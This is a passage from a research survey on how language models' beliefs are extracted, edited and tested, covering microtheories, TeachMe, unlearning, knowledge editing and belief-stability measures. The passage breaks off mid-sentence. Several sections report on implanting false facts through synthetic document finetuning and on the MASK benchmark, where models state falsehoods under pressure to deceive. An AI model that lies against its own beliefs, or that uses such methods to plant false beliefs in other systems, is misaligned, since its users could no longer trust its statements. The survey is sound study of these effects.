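For the science test questions, TREEWISE could ground 84% of the correct answers in Wikipedia alone. When the researchers added all 20,561 of GPT-4's facts, the figure rose to 92%, a gain of about 20 questions. In medicine, where the corpus was Wikipedia plus textbooks, the figure stayed at about 80%.

When TREEWISE chose answers to the science questions, its accuracy was 69.2% with Wikipedia alone and 78% with the full pool of facts added. Lists of 100 or 500 facts generally did not improve accuracy, but lists of 1,000 raised it to 73%, or about ten more right answers out of 249. All three selection rules gave about the same result at that size.

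The largest gains thus came from the raw pool, with all its redundancy, rather than a short list. Still, the 1,000-fact microtheories let TREEWISE ground a similar share of answers to WorldTree with less than a tenth as many facts, and nobody had to write them by hand. Some of their resemblance to WorldTree was intentional, though, since the researchers used WorldTree facts in GPT-4's prompt examples to elicit more of the same kind.

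"Grounded" also means less here than it did for TREEWISE with Wikipedia. With the full pool added, GPT-4 had written 75% of the leaves in the science proofs and 45% of those in the medical proofs. A person can read these sentences but can't check them against a source outside the model. The 75% is on the high side because, when TREEWISE found several proofs of an answer, the researchers counted the one that relied most on GPT-4's facts.

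### Relevance to the topic

Two senior medical students rated 314 of the medical facts from 1 to 5 for how much each would help someone taking the licensing exam. A 4 meant relevant but not specific enough to settle a question, and false statements were supposed to get a 1 or a 2. The students worked separately, and their ratings agreed closely. They then resolved the remaining differences.

Lists chosen by partial coverage averaged at least 4 at every size and scored 0.6 to 1.2 points above random samples from the pool, which often averaged below 3.5. The selection therefore picks out more important facts, at least in the judgment of two people. The advantage over the other lists held until the list reached 1,000 facts. The ratings combine truth with usefulness, so they don't measure how many facts were false.

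Weir and colleagues also propose a measure of how completely a microtheory covers its topic. They call a microtheory relevant to a question if GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, judges that at least one of its facts is essential to the correct answer. A microtheory has a *p-relevance* of 90% if it is relevant to 90% of questions on the topic. They fit a curve to how this figure rises with the number of training questions, and use it to estimate how many questions a new topic would need.

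Reaching 90% would take about 940 training questions in school science and about 8,953 in medicine. With 100 questions, the expected figures are 60% for school science and 30% for medicine. Medical exams often test specific facts, such as the symptoms of a rare disease, that are of little use for other questions. Weir and colleagues doubt that a microtheory is worth building for questions like HotpotQA's, which each concern a different Wikipedia entry.

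A shortened list would need at least as many training questions to reach 90%, because the estimates use the full pool before any facts are removed. One essential fact is also not enough for a proof. The 1,000-fact science list chosen by partial coverage was relevant to about 90% of the test questions but raised accuracy by only four percentage points. Wikipedia may already have supplied many of these facts, or the search may have failed to find the other facts needed for a proof.

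### Whose knowledge the list contains

Weir and colleagues call a microtheory "an interpretable, verifiable window into the model's knowledge of a topic". GPT-4 wrote every fact without being told the right answer, which is better than asking it to defend a given answer. But the prompt included the question and its options, and a model may write a sentence because it fits one of the options.

Entailer and REFLEX usually handle this by asking the model afterwards whether each statement is true, but the microtheory procedure has no such step. GPT-4 was told to list facts it believed and later to sort them into general and specific, but it was never asked about a fact on its own. By Tafjord and colleagues' definition of belief, the list contains statements that GPT-4 generated but may not believe. Checking a list of 1,000 would take only 1,000 short questions, or 2,000 with the negations, and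 would have made the claim much stronger.

TREEWISE used ChatGPT, not GPT-4, to filter out invalid steps. The proofs therefore show only that ChatGPT classified the steps from GPT-4's statements to the answer as valid. A fact could be included in the list even if GPT-4 would classify a step that uses it as invalid.

The choice of proofs matters even more because TREEWISE ran only on correct answers during construction. Entailer's false belief that desert plants crowd together to save water would seldom help prove a correct answer, so the method would tend to drop a belief like that. This is sensible for building a reference work, but someone deciding how far to trust a model would also want to see its mistakes. One way to find them would be to run the same procedure on the model's wrong answers.

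Weir and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from 2024. It supplied 11,082 facts, compared with GPT-4's 16,722, and TREEWISE could prove 476 of the training answers from them, down from 562 with GPT-4's facts. The comparison covers the number and usefulness of the facts but not their content, so it doesn't show whether the two models disagree about medicine or Mixtral simply wrote less.

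### Later work on extracting a model's knowledge

Weir's online publication list includes only one paper on microtheories. The more recent papers, including VeriCoT, are mostly about checking reasoning with formal logic.

Other research extracts a model's knowledge without exam questions. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, start from a single name, such as Hammurabi, and ask the model for facts about it as subject, relation and object. Each new name among the objects becomes a subject in turn, until no new names appear. They argue, following earlier work, that a fixed set of questions can't reveal what a model knows beyond them, and this applies to microtheories as well. But questions do limit the output. Without them, Llama 4 Scout had reached 2.5 million facts on the subject of ancient Babylon after 96 hours and was still producing more, mostly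 invented.

Giordano and Razniewski also tested whether a second run gives the same result, which Weir and colleagues don't report. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each of three subjects with identical settings. The runs were similar in size, but only 33% to 51% of the names produced by either of two runs appeared in both, depending on the subject. Counting close matches in meaning, 58% to 69% of the names in one run had a counterpart in the other. Well-known names recurred more reliably than obscure ones.

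These figures are for names rather than general principles, so they can't be applied directly to a microtheory. But they suggest that a second microtheory from GPT-4 would again include the Earth's rotation and the inheritance of traits, while the hundreds of facts that each help answer only one question could be quite different.

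## Changing a belief to see whether the answer changes

A proof or a microtheory lists statements that would support an answer, but the model might give the same answer without believing them. One way to test this is to change the model's belief in one of those statements. If the answer depends on that statement, the answer should change, and changing an unrelated belief should not affect it.

Suppose a model answers that a magnet can pick up a paperclip, with a proof that includes "A paperclip is a piece of steel wire". Researchers then get the model to accept that paperclips are plastic. If the answer changes to no, it probably depended on what paperclips are made of. But the researchers should also make a similar change to an unrelated belief, such as one about owls. If that changes the answer about the magnet too, the intervention has disturbed the model in general, and the first result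 is little evidence that the answer depended on the belief about paperclips.

An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret. The intervention may have failed, so researchers need to check separately whether the model now accepts that paperclips are plastic. Or the answer may have other support, such as text about people picking up paperclips with magnets. A changed answer can also mislead if the intervention changed the answer directly rather than through the belief.

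Whether the language model's direct answer changes is a better test than whether Entailer's choice changes, because no program computes that direct answer from the premises. Entailer's program calculates its choice from the premises' scores, so a lower score for one premise can change the choice by arithmetic alone.

### Corrections in TeachMe

Tafjord and colleagues illustrated the idea with a hypothetical dialogue. Entailer answers that a magnet can attract a penny because pennies are made of copper and copper is magnetic. The user objects that copper is not magnetic, and the answer becomes correct. They described this kind of teaching as a conjecture.

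Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built a working version, TeachMe, which adds a memory to Entailer's model.

1. The user asks a question whose answer they know, and TeachMe shows its best proof.
2. If the answer is wrong, the user looks for the fault. They can mark a premise as false, supply a missing fact or reject the entailment step.
3. TeachMe stores the corrected facts as English sentences.
4. When someone asks a later question, a search based on shared words retrieves up to five stored sentences.
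5. The model receives these sentences as context when it writes and scores proofs. The program also makes it write one proof that starts with each retrieved sentence, plus one with a free choice of premises.
6. The option with the highest-scoring proof wins, as in Entailer.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues show the real system answering the penny question, where the user had to do more to correct it than in the hypothetical dialogue. TeachMe first based its wrong answer on the premise that a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user told it that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe used this fact but still gave the wrong answer, now based on the premise "A magnet can attract copper". The answer changed only after the user rejected that premise too. A user who stopped after the first correction might have concluded that the penny's material was irrelevant to the answer, when the model had switched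 to another premise that supported the same wrong answer.

In the larger experiment, a program simulated the user. For every training question that TeachMe got wrong, the program took the main fact from the dataset's explanation, such as "Metals conduct electricity", and added it to the memory. The training questions included 4,957 from OBQA and 1,348 from QuaRTz. TeachMe then answered new questions with no further help.

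| | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| TeachMe, empty memory | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| TeachMe, after simulated teaching | 77.0% | 75.9% |
| Entailer, six candidate proofs, no user facts | 75.2% | 75.4% |

The last row comes from Tafjord and colleagues' experiments on the same test questions, and it suggests that much of TeachMe's gain came from writing more proofs rather than from the corrections. With five retrieved facts, TeachMe writes six proofs per option instead of one. Entailer also considered six proofs at the root, and without any user facts it came within about nine questions of the taught system on OBQA and three on QuaRTz. A run with irrelevant facts in TeachMe's memory would have separated the two effects, since the model would have written just as many proofs, but Dalvi Mishra and colleagues report no such run.

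The simulated user also never looked at a proof. It added the main fact whether or not the model already accepted it, so this experiment doesn't test what happens when someone corrects a false belief.

Teaching changed 74 of the 500 OBQA answers from wrong to right. Since the number of right answers rose by only 22, about 52 must have changed from right to wrong. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues read the proofs for 50 of the improved answers. In 28% the proof used the main fact, and in another 28% it used a different relevant fact. In 20% it used a distantly related fact, and in 24% the fact was irrelevant and the proof incoherent. They count the first three groups, about three quarters of the proofs, as good reasoning. But their example from the third group uses "The mantle is a layer of the Earth" to help prove that a decaying log enriches the soil, and without that group the share is 56%.

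TeachMe still got some questions wrong after teaching. In 78% of the 50 examined, the memory lacked the needed fact or the search failed to retrieve it. The correction never reached the model in these cases, so the wrong answers don't show how the model would have responded to it.

Eight real users from the researchers' institute looked for faults in TeachMe's proofs. Each worked through five questions, making 13.5 corrections on average in about 19 minutes. TeachMe's accuracy on 26 related test questions rose from 38% to 55%. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues had chosen topics on which TeachMe did badly, so it had unusual room to improve. Only 12% of the users' actions marked a fact as false. Most supplied a fact or pointed to one the system should use, so even here the gain came mainly from added information.

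In three cases in this trial, an unrelated fact changed a correct answer to a wrong one. TeachMe had correctly answered that salmon use gills to breathe water. It then retrieved a user's sentence about animals navigating by magnetic patterns, which shifted the scores just enough for a bad proof about penguins to score highest. An unrelated fact should not change the answer, and without a control run it's hard to say how many of the improvements also came from unrelated facts.

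TeachMe never changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so the sentence about copper has no effect unless the search retrieves it. A corrected answer may therefore show only that the model can use a sentence included in its input. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also don't report the model's direct answers with the retrieved facts in the prompt, so the experiment tests the whole system rather than the model's own answer.

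### Unlearning the belief behind a wrong answer

In *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025) changed model weights through *unlearning*, further training that makes a model less likely to produce particular text.

They first had to find the belief behind each wrong answer. They gave the model the question, followed by "The concise fact to solve the problem is that", a blank, and the answer it had given. A search program then looked for a sentence to fill the blank. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, it tries to find the sentence *b* that maximises

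P(*b* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *b*)

The first factor is how likely the model is to write the sentence after reading the question. The second is how likely it is to give the answer after reading the question and the sentence. The program builds the sentence one piece at a time, looks ahead to see how the text would continue, and gradually gives more weight to the second factor. Niwa and colleagues ran this search with the wrong answer to find a belief to suppress, and with the right answer to find one to strengthen.

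In one case, a model answered that the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, has the best camouflage in the Sahara. The search then produced a sentence saying that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the Sahara's sand. Believing this would give the model a reason for its answer, but the program selected the sentence because it leads to that answer, so the sentence may not have influenced the original answer. Niwa and colleagues also don't ask the model whether the sentence is true, so it may not be a belief even in Tafjord and colleagues' minimal sense.

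The unlearning step changes the weights to maximise

E[*L*(wrong answer, its belief)] − λ · E[*L*(right answer, its belief)]

where *L* is the loss, which is higher the less likely the model is to produce the text, E is an average over the training examples, and λ was 0.5. The training therefore makes the wrong answer and its belief less likely, and the right answer and its belief more likely.

The experiments used three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (OLMo, Pythia and RedPajama) and questions from HotpotQA, OBQA and SciQ, another set of science questions. After the training, the models answered directly, without writing out any beliefs, and correctly answered 87% to 94% of the training questions they had previously missed. This is weak evidence about beliefs, because the training also targeted the answers. When Niwa and colleagues trained on the answers alone, the models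 still got 83% to 93% of these questions right.

Results on new questions are more informative. These are the scores for OLMo:

| | Original model | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.9% | 39.6% | 46.2% |
| SciQ | 68.9% | 62.0% | 71.4% |
| OBQA | 71.7% | 65.8% | 75.4% |

Across all three models and datasets, training with beliefs raised accuracy by 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points over the original model, while training on answers alone lowered it every time. Niwa and colleagues highlight a gain of up to 9.6 points, which is measured against the answers-only model rather than the original.

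Adding the sentences clearly helped, but they may not have been the beliefs behind the wrong answers. Each correction also taught the model a sentence that supports a right answer, and that alone could have produced the gain. When Niwa and colleagues suppressed training passages that seemed to have influenced the wrong answers, the models usually got slightly worse. They don't report suppressing a belief from an unrelated question, which would be a closer control, or suppressing beliefs without strengthening others.

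After the intervention, models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 11% of the training questions they had previously answered correctly. For OLMo on HotpotQA's 70,000 training questions, the percentages imply that about 4,200 answers improved and 2,500 got worse. Overall accuracy still rose, but the intervention broke too many correct answers to show which answer depended on which belief.

### Whether an edited fact spreads

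*Knowledge editing* is meant to be more precise, by changing a single fact in a model's weights. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such an edit also changes the model's answers about facts that follow from it. For instance, one edit makes a model say that the musician Prince has a sibling named Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also say that Prince is Carminowe's sibling, but still give the same answer about who Prince's mother is.

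The RippleEdits test includes the checks that TeachMe lacks. It counts only edits that succeeded, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. It also includes questions about facts that the edit should not change.

Average accuracy after an edit to the weights was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the method. Facts that follow logically from the edit were often the hardest. With the editing method ROME on the model GPT-J, accuracy on these facts was 53.8% for edits about randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% for edits about popular ones. Accuracy was also low on facts that should have stayed the same. GPT-2 still answered only 34% to 39% of them correctly, depending on the editing method.

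Cohen and colleagues looked at 200 cases in which ROME edits to LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, failed to spread to related facts. The model gave its original answer in only 20.5% of them. In the rest, its output was a wrong answer, a statement that the answer was unknown, or unrelated text. So if a model can't answer the question about the magnet after an edit about paperclips, the cause could be damage to the model rather than the answer's dependence on the edited belief.

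Prompting the unedited model with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, worked better than editing the weights, beating ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. The models could evidently draw many of the consequences when the prompt stated the fact, so poor reasoning can't explain all their failures after a weight edit.

These models are all from 2023 or earlier. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on two newer models that work differently from the usual kind, and found accuracies of 33% and 50% on logical consequences. However, these figures are based on only nine and eight edits. High scores can also be misleading, since *PropMEND* (2025) points out that a model can answer some RippleEdits questions by copying the edited fact.

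An edit can also damage facts that have no obvious connection to it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) attributes some of this damage to similarities in how the model represents the facts internally. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues give an example in which an attempt to remove a model's knowledge of virology also affects what it knows about allergies. A control that tests one or two unrelated beliefs could easily miss effects like these.

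### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

A more thorough method, *synthetic document finetuning*, trains a model on many invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a direct edit to the weights and with a persuasive instruction in the prompt. The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, some plausible and some absurd. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

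To test whether a fact had spread, the researchers gave the model tasks that depend on the fact but don't mention it. They might ask it to write code for a smart oven, list safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

Direct edits mostly failed these tests. Document training and prompting both passed most of them, except on absurd facts. Because prompting passed too, a model that applies a new fact to its consequences may have changed its belief, or it may only be using a sentence it has just read. TeachMe has the same ambiguity.

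Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or by having another model argue against the false fact over several turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and defended it. Longer reasoning made little difference either. In a test on Qwen3-32B, a smaller model trained to reason before answering, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

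Belief in absurd facts was less robust and could depend on the task. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. If a proof used this law as a premise, whether the model "believed" it would depend on how someone asked.

The results are also limited as evidence about entailment because the documents come from a long description of a world in which the fact is true, and that description includes some of the fact's implications. A model that gives the right safety rules for a 450°F bakery may have worked them out from the temperature, or it may have read something similar in training. To tell these apart, researchers would have to leave chosen consequences out of the documents and test the model on them.

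Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured more directly whether a model believes a fact or has only read it. They count a response as belief only if the model acts on the fact without naming the prompt as its source, in either its answer or its reasoning. By this measure, the original version of Qwen3-8B hardly ever believed a false fact in its prompt. When it went along with one, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. The model in TeachMe could well be using corrections in the same way, without believing them.

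Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact. Afterwards the model often treated a new fact in the prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the rate further on some tests, but they acknowledge that training against a measure makes it less trustworthy. A model can learn to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believes.

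They also found that ordinary document training, where each model learns one false fact, made models much worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. The version trained on thousands of facts kept most of this ability. All their models kept their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. General test scores are therefore not a sufficient control, because they can stay the same while a model becomes more likely to treat invented things as real.

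All of these experiments need a way to confirm that the belief itself has changed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that confirming this is about as hard after document training as it is for a belief the model picked up in ordinary training. The model may be playing a role, and it may accept the statement in one context and reject it in another. Researchers know which fact they tried to implant, but they still have to question the model to find out whether they succeeded.

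## Whether a yes or no answer reveals a stored belief

Entailer, TeachMe and REFLEX all count a statement as a belief if the model accepts it when asked. The test takes little compute, works for any statement, and produces a number that a search can use. But a yes could come from something the model learned in training, a quick inference, or a tendency to agree with plausible sentences, and the proof would look the same in each case.

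### Belief as a disposition

One defence of the test relies on the view that believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true. Someone who believes a shop is closed will say so when asked and won't walk there to buy bread. A language model mostly writes text, so its answer to a direct question is a sensible place to start.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that believing something means fitting a whole pattern of dispositions, covering what a person says, does, infers and feels. Answering yes is only one of those dispositions, and someone who fits only part of the pattern is an in-between case. Slocum and colleagues' model would be such a case, because it used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve problems but called the law false when looking for errors in a text. A yes-or-no test has to classify the model as either believing the law or not believing it.

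*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a related view, interpretationism. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if its behaviour is predictable enough on the assumption that it is rational and has them, whatever happens inside it. On both views, the value of a yes depends on what else it predicts. If a model that accepts "Steel contains iron" also gives fitting answers about rust and magnets, there is a practical reason to say that it believes the sentence.

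### Stored and composed statements

The sentence "Steel contains iron" probably occurs many times in a model's training text. "A paperclip weighs less than a cathedral" may not occur at all, but a model will accept it too. The model could have stored the sentence about steel, but it probably works out its answer about the paperclip when asked, from what it has learned about paperclips and cathedrals. In the same way, a person who has never considered whether a giraffe is taller than a teapot will still say yes at once.

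The distinction between stored and inferred beliefs is blurry for a language model because its weights don't contain a list of sentences. Roughly, a model has stored a statement if it can produce it without inferring it from other statements, so that changing the others wouldn't change its answer. Testing this would require editing one belief without affecting the rest, which current methods do badly.

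A leaf in a proof may be a belief the model had stored or one it inferred when questioned. Entailer decides whether to stop at a leaf using only scores and depth, not how the model arrived at those scores. In the armor example, the program kept "A suit of armor is made of metal" as a leaf and discarded the proof from steel. The model may have stored that sentence, or it may have inferred it from its beliefs about steel while computing the direct score. If it inferred the sentence this way, the program discarded a proof that matched the model's own reasoning.

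If the model works out its verdict on a leaf from other statements instead of retrieving it, the leaf looks basic but the verdict depends on statements the reader can't see. The leaf can still be a belief on the dispositional view, as long as the model reaches the same verdict each time and its other behaviour fits. So whether a leaf counts as a belief depends more on whether the verdict is stable than on whether it was stored, and stability is easier to measure.

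### Asking more than once

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie, which requires establishing what a model believes before showing that it said something else. It defines a belief as the answer a model gives when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

They ask a neutral question three times. If the proposition is yes-or-no, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model reads the replies and records which answer each one gives. If the replies conflict or show no knowledge, the verdict is "no belief", a category that Entailer's cutoff at 0.5 doesn't have.

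Larger models passed these consistency checks more often, and Ren and colleagues take this as support for studying beliefs in language models. The three repeats are a weak check because they mostly detect random variation in the model's choice of words. A model that composes its verdict the same way every time will pass them. The indirect questions are more demanding because the model must give compatible answers to different prompts.

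MASK also shows how much a model's statements can depend on their setting. Its 1,500 examples include prompts that give the model a reason to say something false, such as serving the aims of a role it is playing. GPT-4o contradicted the answer it gave to a neutral prompt in 44.5% of the examples, Grok 2 in 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. When GPT-4o was asked a follow-up question about its honesty, outside the situation, its reply agreed with the test's classification in 83.6% of the clear cases. The pressure seems to have changed what the model said in that situation more than what it would accept elsewhere. This counts in favour of Entailer's bare question "Is X true?", which puts no pressure on the model to lie.

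### Questions about neighbouring facts

A model can give the same answer every time and still abandon it easily. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on that answer.

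Xu and colleagues suspected that a fact is more robust if the model also knows the facts around it. They collected 2,000 facts with about eight neighbouring questions each, covering things that the fact presupposes, implies or is closely associated with. Their score is

*S* = *p*(target) × [*p*(neighbour 1) × … × *p*(neighbour *m*)]^(1/*m*)

where each *p* is the share of attempts in which the model gave the correct answer. If a model always gets the target and three of its four neighbours right, but gets the fourth right only half of the time, the score is about 0.84. One neighbour that the model always gets wrong brings the score down to zero, even if it knows everything else.

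They then compared facts with high and low scores, using only facts the model had answered correctly every time. In the test below, other speakers in the prompt either gave a wrong answer or discussed a plausible wrong candidate. The figures are the relative falls in accuracy for the top and bottom 35% of facts by score.

| Model | High-scoring facts | Low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
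| Qwen3-30B, standard | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The neighbours provide information that 30 identical answers don't. But the size of the effect depends on the type and amount of interference. The standard Qwen3 model still got 70.8% of its low-scoring facts right here, far more than in the first experiment. Writing a chain of thought sometimes made accuracy fall further, but asking the model to reconsider its answer usually helped.

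Xu and colleagues describe high-scoring facts as structured beliefs and low-scoring ones as isolated memorisation. This differs from the distinction between composed and stored statements, since a model could store a fact and all of its neighbours. Their score also counts only correct answers, so it measures knowledge rather than belief. Entailer's false belief that desert plants crowd together would score zero, however firmly the model held it. A check for a proof's leaves should instead test whether the model's answers to neighbouring questions fit the leaf, even if the leaf is false.

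### One degree of belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder tested belief through decisions as well as direct questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision that depended on that likelihood, such as whether to vote against a player or accept a bet.

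The researchers assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, explains all 16 responses to a case. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, they used the formula

log odds of yes = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × log odds of *z*

The log odds of a probability *p* is log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Because *β*ⱼ is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. The values of *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ stay the same across cases, so only *z* can account for differences between patients or players. If a model's responses are inconsistent with one another, no choice of *z* will predict them well.

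For the strongest models, a *z* inferred from some responses correctly predicted the order of the others 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Those models' choices also depended on framing, and they often acted only at a higher probability if the prompt described the action as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

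Smolin and Wilder also found that asking the best models directly for a probability, just once, gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. This is the best available evidence for self-querying, since it shows that a direct answer can summarise how a model will behave elsewhere. Direct answers were considerably less informative for weak models, and Entailer and REFLEX ran on T5, which is older than all nine models tested.

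The result is weak evidence about whether models store beliefs. A model can't have stored a belief about who was the werewolf in a game it has only just read about, so it must have formed that belief from the prompt. Strong models still acted on it consistently, so a model can behave coherently even when it forms its verdict on the spot.

A further experiment shows more directly how a model composes its answer. Two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about the same case several times without having to give a probability. After each piece of reasoning, the researchers repeatedly asked for one. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. So if a model reasons before it judges a leaf, one run could accept the leaf and another could reject it.

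### Stability among other beliefs

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ask whether a model's belief holds up when considered together with the other statements the model doesn't reject. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile, but asking one yes or no question about each city wouldn't show this.

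They define the stability of a believed statement *P* as

γ(*P*) = number of statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t* ÷ number of all *x*

where *x* ranges over the other statements that the model believes or suspends judgment on, Pr(*P* | *x*) is its support for *P* given *x*, and *t* is the lowest support it gives to anything it believes. If *P* stays above *t* with 88 out of 100 other statements, its stability is 0.88.

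Dies and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, false or neither, instead of asking the model. To measure conditional support, they applied a probe to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. The support for a belief on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

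To see whether stability predicts behaviour, they paired beliefs that had similar support but different stability. The model first judged each statement true or false, and then a simulated user challenged it three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the probability of the original answer changed more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The probability could rise or fall, and the model did not necessarily change its answer.

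The effects were small and uncertain. The median differences in movement were between 0.011 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations. The direction is fairly consistent, but the measure is not yet very informative about an individual leaf. Many of the statements used as *x* are also unrelated to *P*, and some are about invented places such as "Norminsk". If one of these lowers the model's support for the location of Oslo, the change is a response to an irrelevant sentence rather than to evidence.

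Dies and colleagues point out that high stability isn't always desirable either. A false belief that survives every challenge is perfectly stable. Knowing that a false belief is stable still helps a reader of a proof, because the mistake is likely to appear in other answers.

### What a model writes and what it accepts

Entailer's filter is useful only because a model sometimes writes sentences that it later rejects. Part of this mismatch would exist even in a perfectly rational system. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which can both be correct answers to a question, though a model should write "heart attack" more often because people do.

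Rodriguez and colleagues derive how the two should relate. For an ideal agent,

*p*ᵥ ÷ (1 − *p*ᵥ) = (*p*₊ ÷ *p*₋) × *r*

where *p*ᵥ is the probability that it accepts an answer, *p*₊ is the probability that it writes the answer when asked for a correct one, and *p*₋ is the probability that it writes it when asked for an incorrect one. The factor *r* corrects for any remaining difference in how readily it uses the phrase in the two situations, and they treat it as roughly 1.

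Suppose a model writes "heart attack" with a probability of 0.6 when asked for a correct answer and 0.006 when asked for an incorrect one. For "myocardial infarction", the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.0003. Both ratios are 100, so the model should accept each answer with a probability of about 0.99, although it is twenty times as likely to write "heart attack". The model may therefore believe a premise that it seldom writes. However, the formula describes an ideal agent, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that language models don't have internally consistent beliefs of this kind.

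The more worrying mismatch occurs when a model writes something to meet a requirement and then denies that the text meets it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured this in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with tests on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models averaged 0.89 when they gave an example of a concept and then judged whether it was one. They averaged 0.66 when they wrote a correct answer with a sound explanation and then judged the explanation. If chance agreement on that second test is one half, the two responses agreed about 83% of the time. The problem that Entailer's filter addresses therefore persists in much newer models.

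A model's agreement with itself doesn't make its output reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more self-consistent models also reproduced more of the medical mistakes that doctors had identified in an earlier collection. This held only between models, and within one model, consistency on a concept didn't predict where it would make mistakes. The researchers also acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

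*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept their own errors. Six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images, without being told which model had written each answer. Every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was its own, at 2.32 to 8.53 times the odds for other models' answers. These figures are adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were. At those ratios, a model that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own. Entailer may well have the same bias, because one network both writes and judges its premises.

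### Standards for belief, and a sceptic

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling something inside a model belief-like. It should generally track the truth (*accuracy*), fit with the model's other beliefs (*coherence*), work the same way across subjects (*uniformity*) and guide what the model does (*use*). A single yes meets none of these criteria. Many verdicts together can show accuracy, and REFLEX tests coherence when it looks for violated rules. Use is harder to show, because Entailer checks a leaf with a separate query, which doesn't reveal whether the model relied on that leaf when it answered the original question.

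In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also look at both internal representations and dispositions to act. Their approach is stricter than interpretationism, because a system could behave predictably without representing the facts in question.

*Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* gives a reason for caution whenever we ascribe beliefs to a language model. Language models write like competent speakers, but their structure and function are very different from a person's, so similar answers needn't have similar causes. People's answers are good evidence of belief partly because we know a great deal about how people work. A model trained on text written by people with beliefs could reproduce their answers without having the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all of their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

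Incoherence alone doesn't prove the sceptic right, however. In *Do LLMs Have Beliefs*, Wilder argues that any behaviour fits some set of beliefs if the set is strange enough, so ascribing beliefs is informative only relative to a standard of rationality, which people also fall short of. The sceptic and the defender can still agree on whether a model's verdict holds up in other settings, which is what someone reading a proof most needs to know.

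### A better check for a leaf

A better check would ask about each leaf in several ways, always in a fresh conversation without the original question or its answer. For the leaf "Steel contains iron", the check could include the following:

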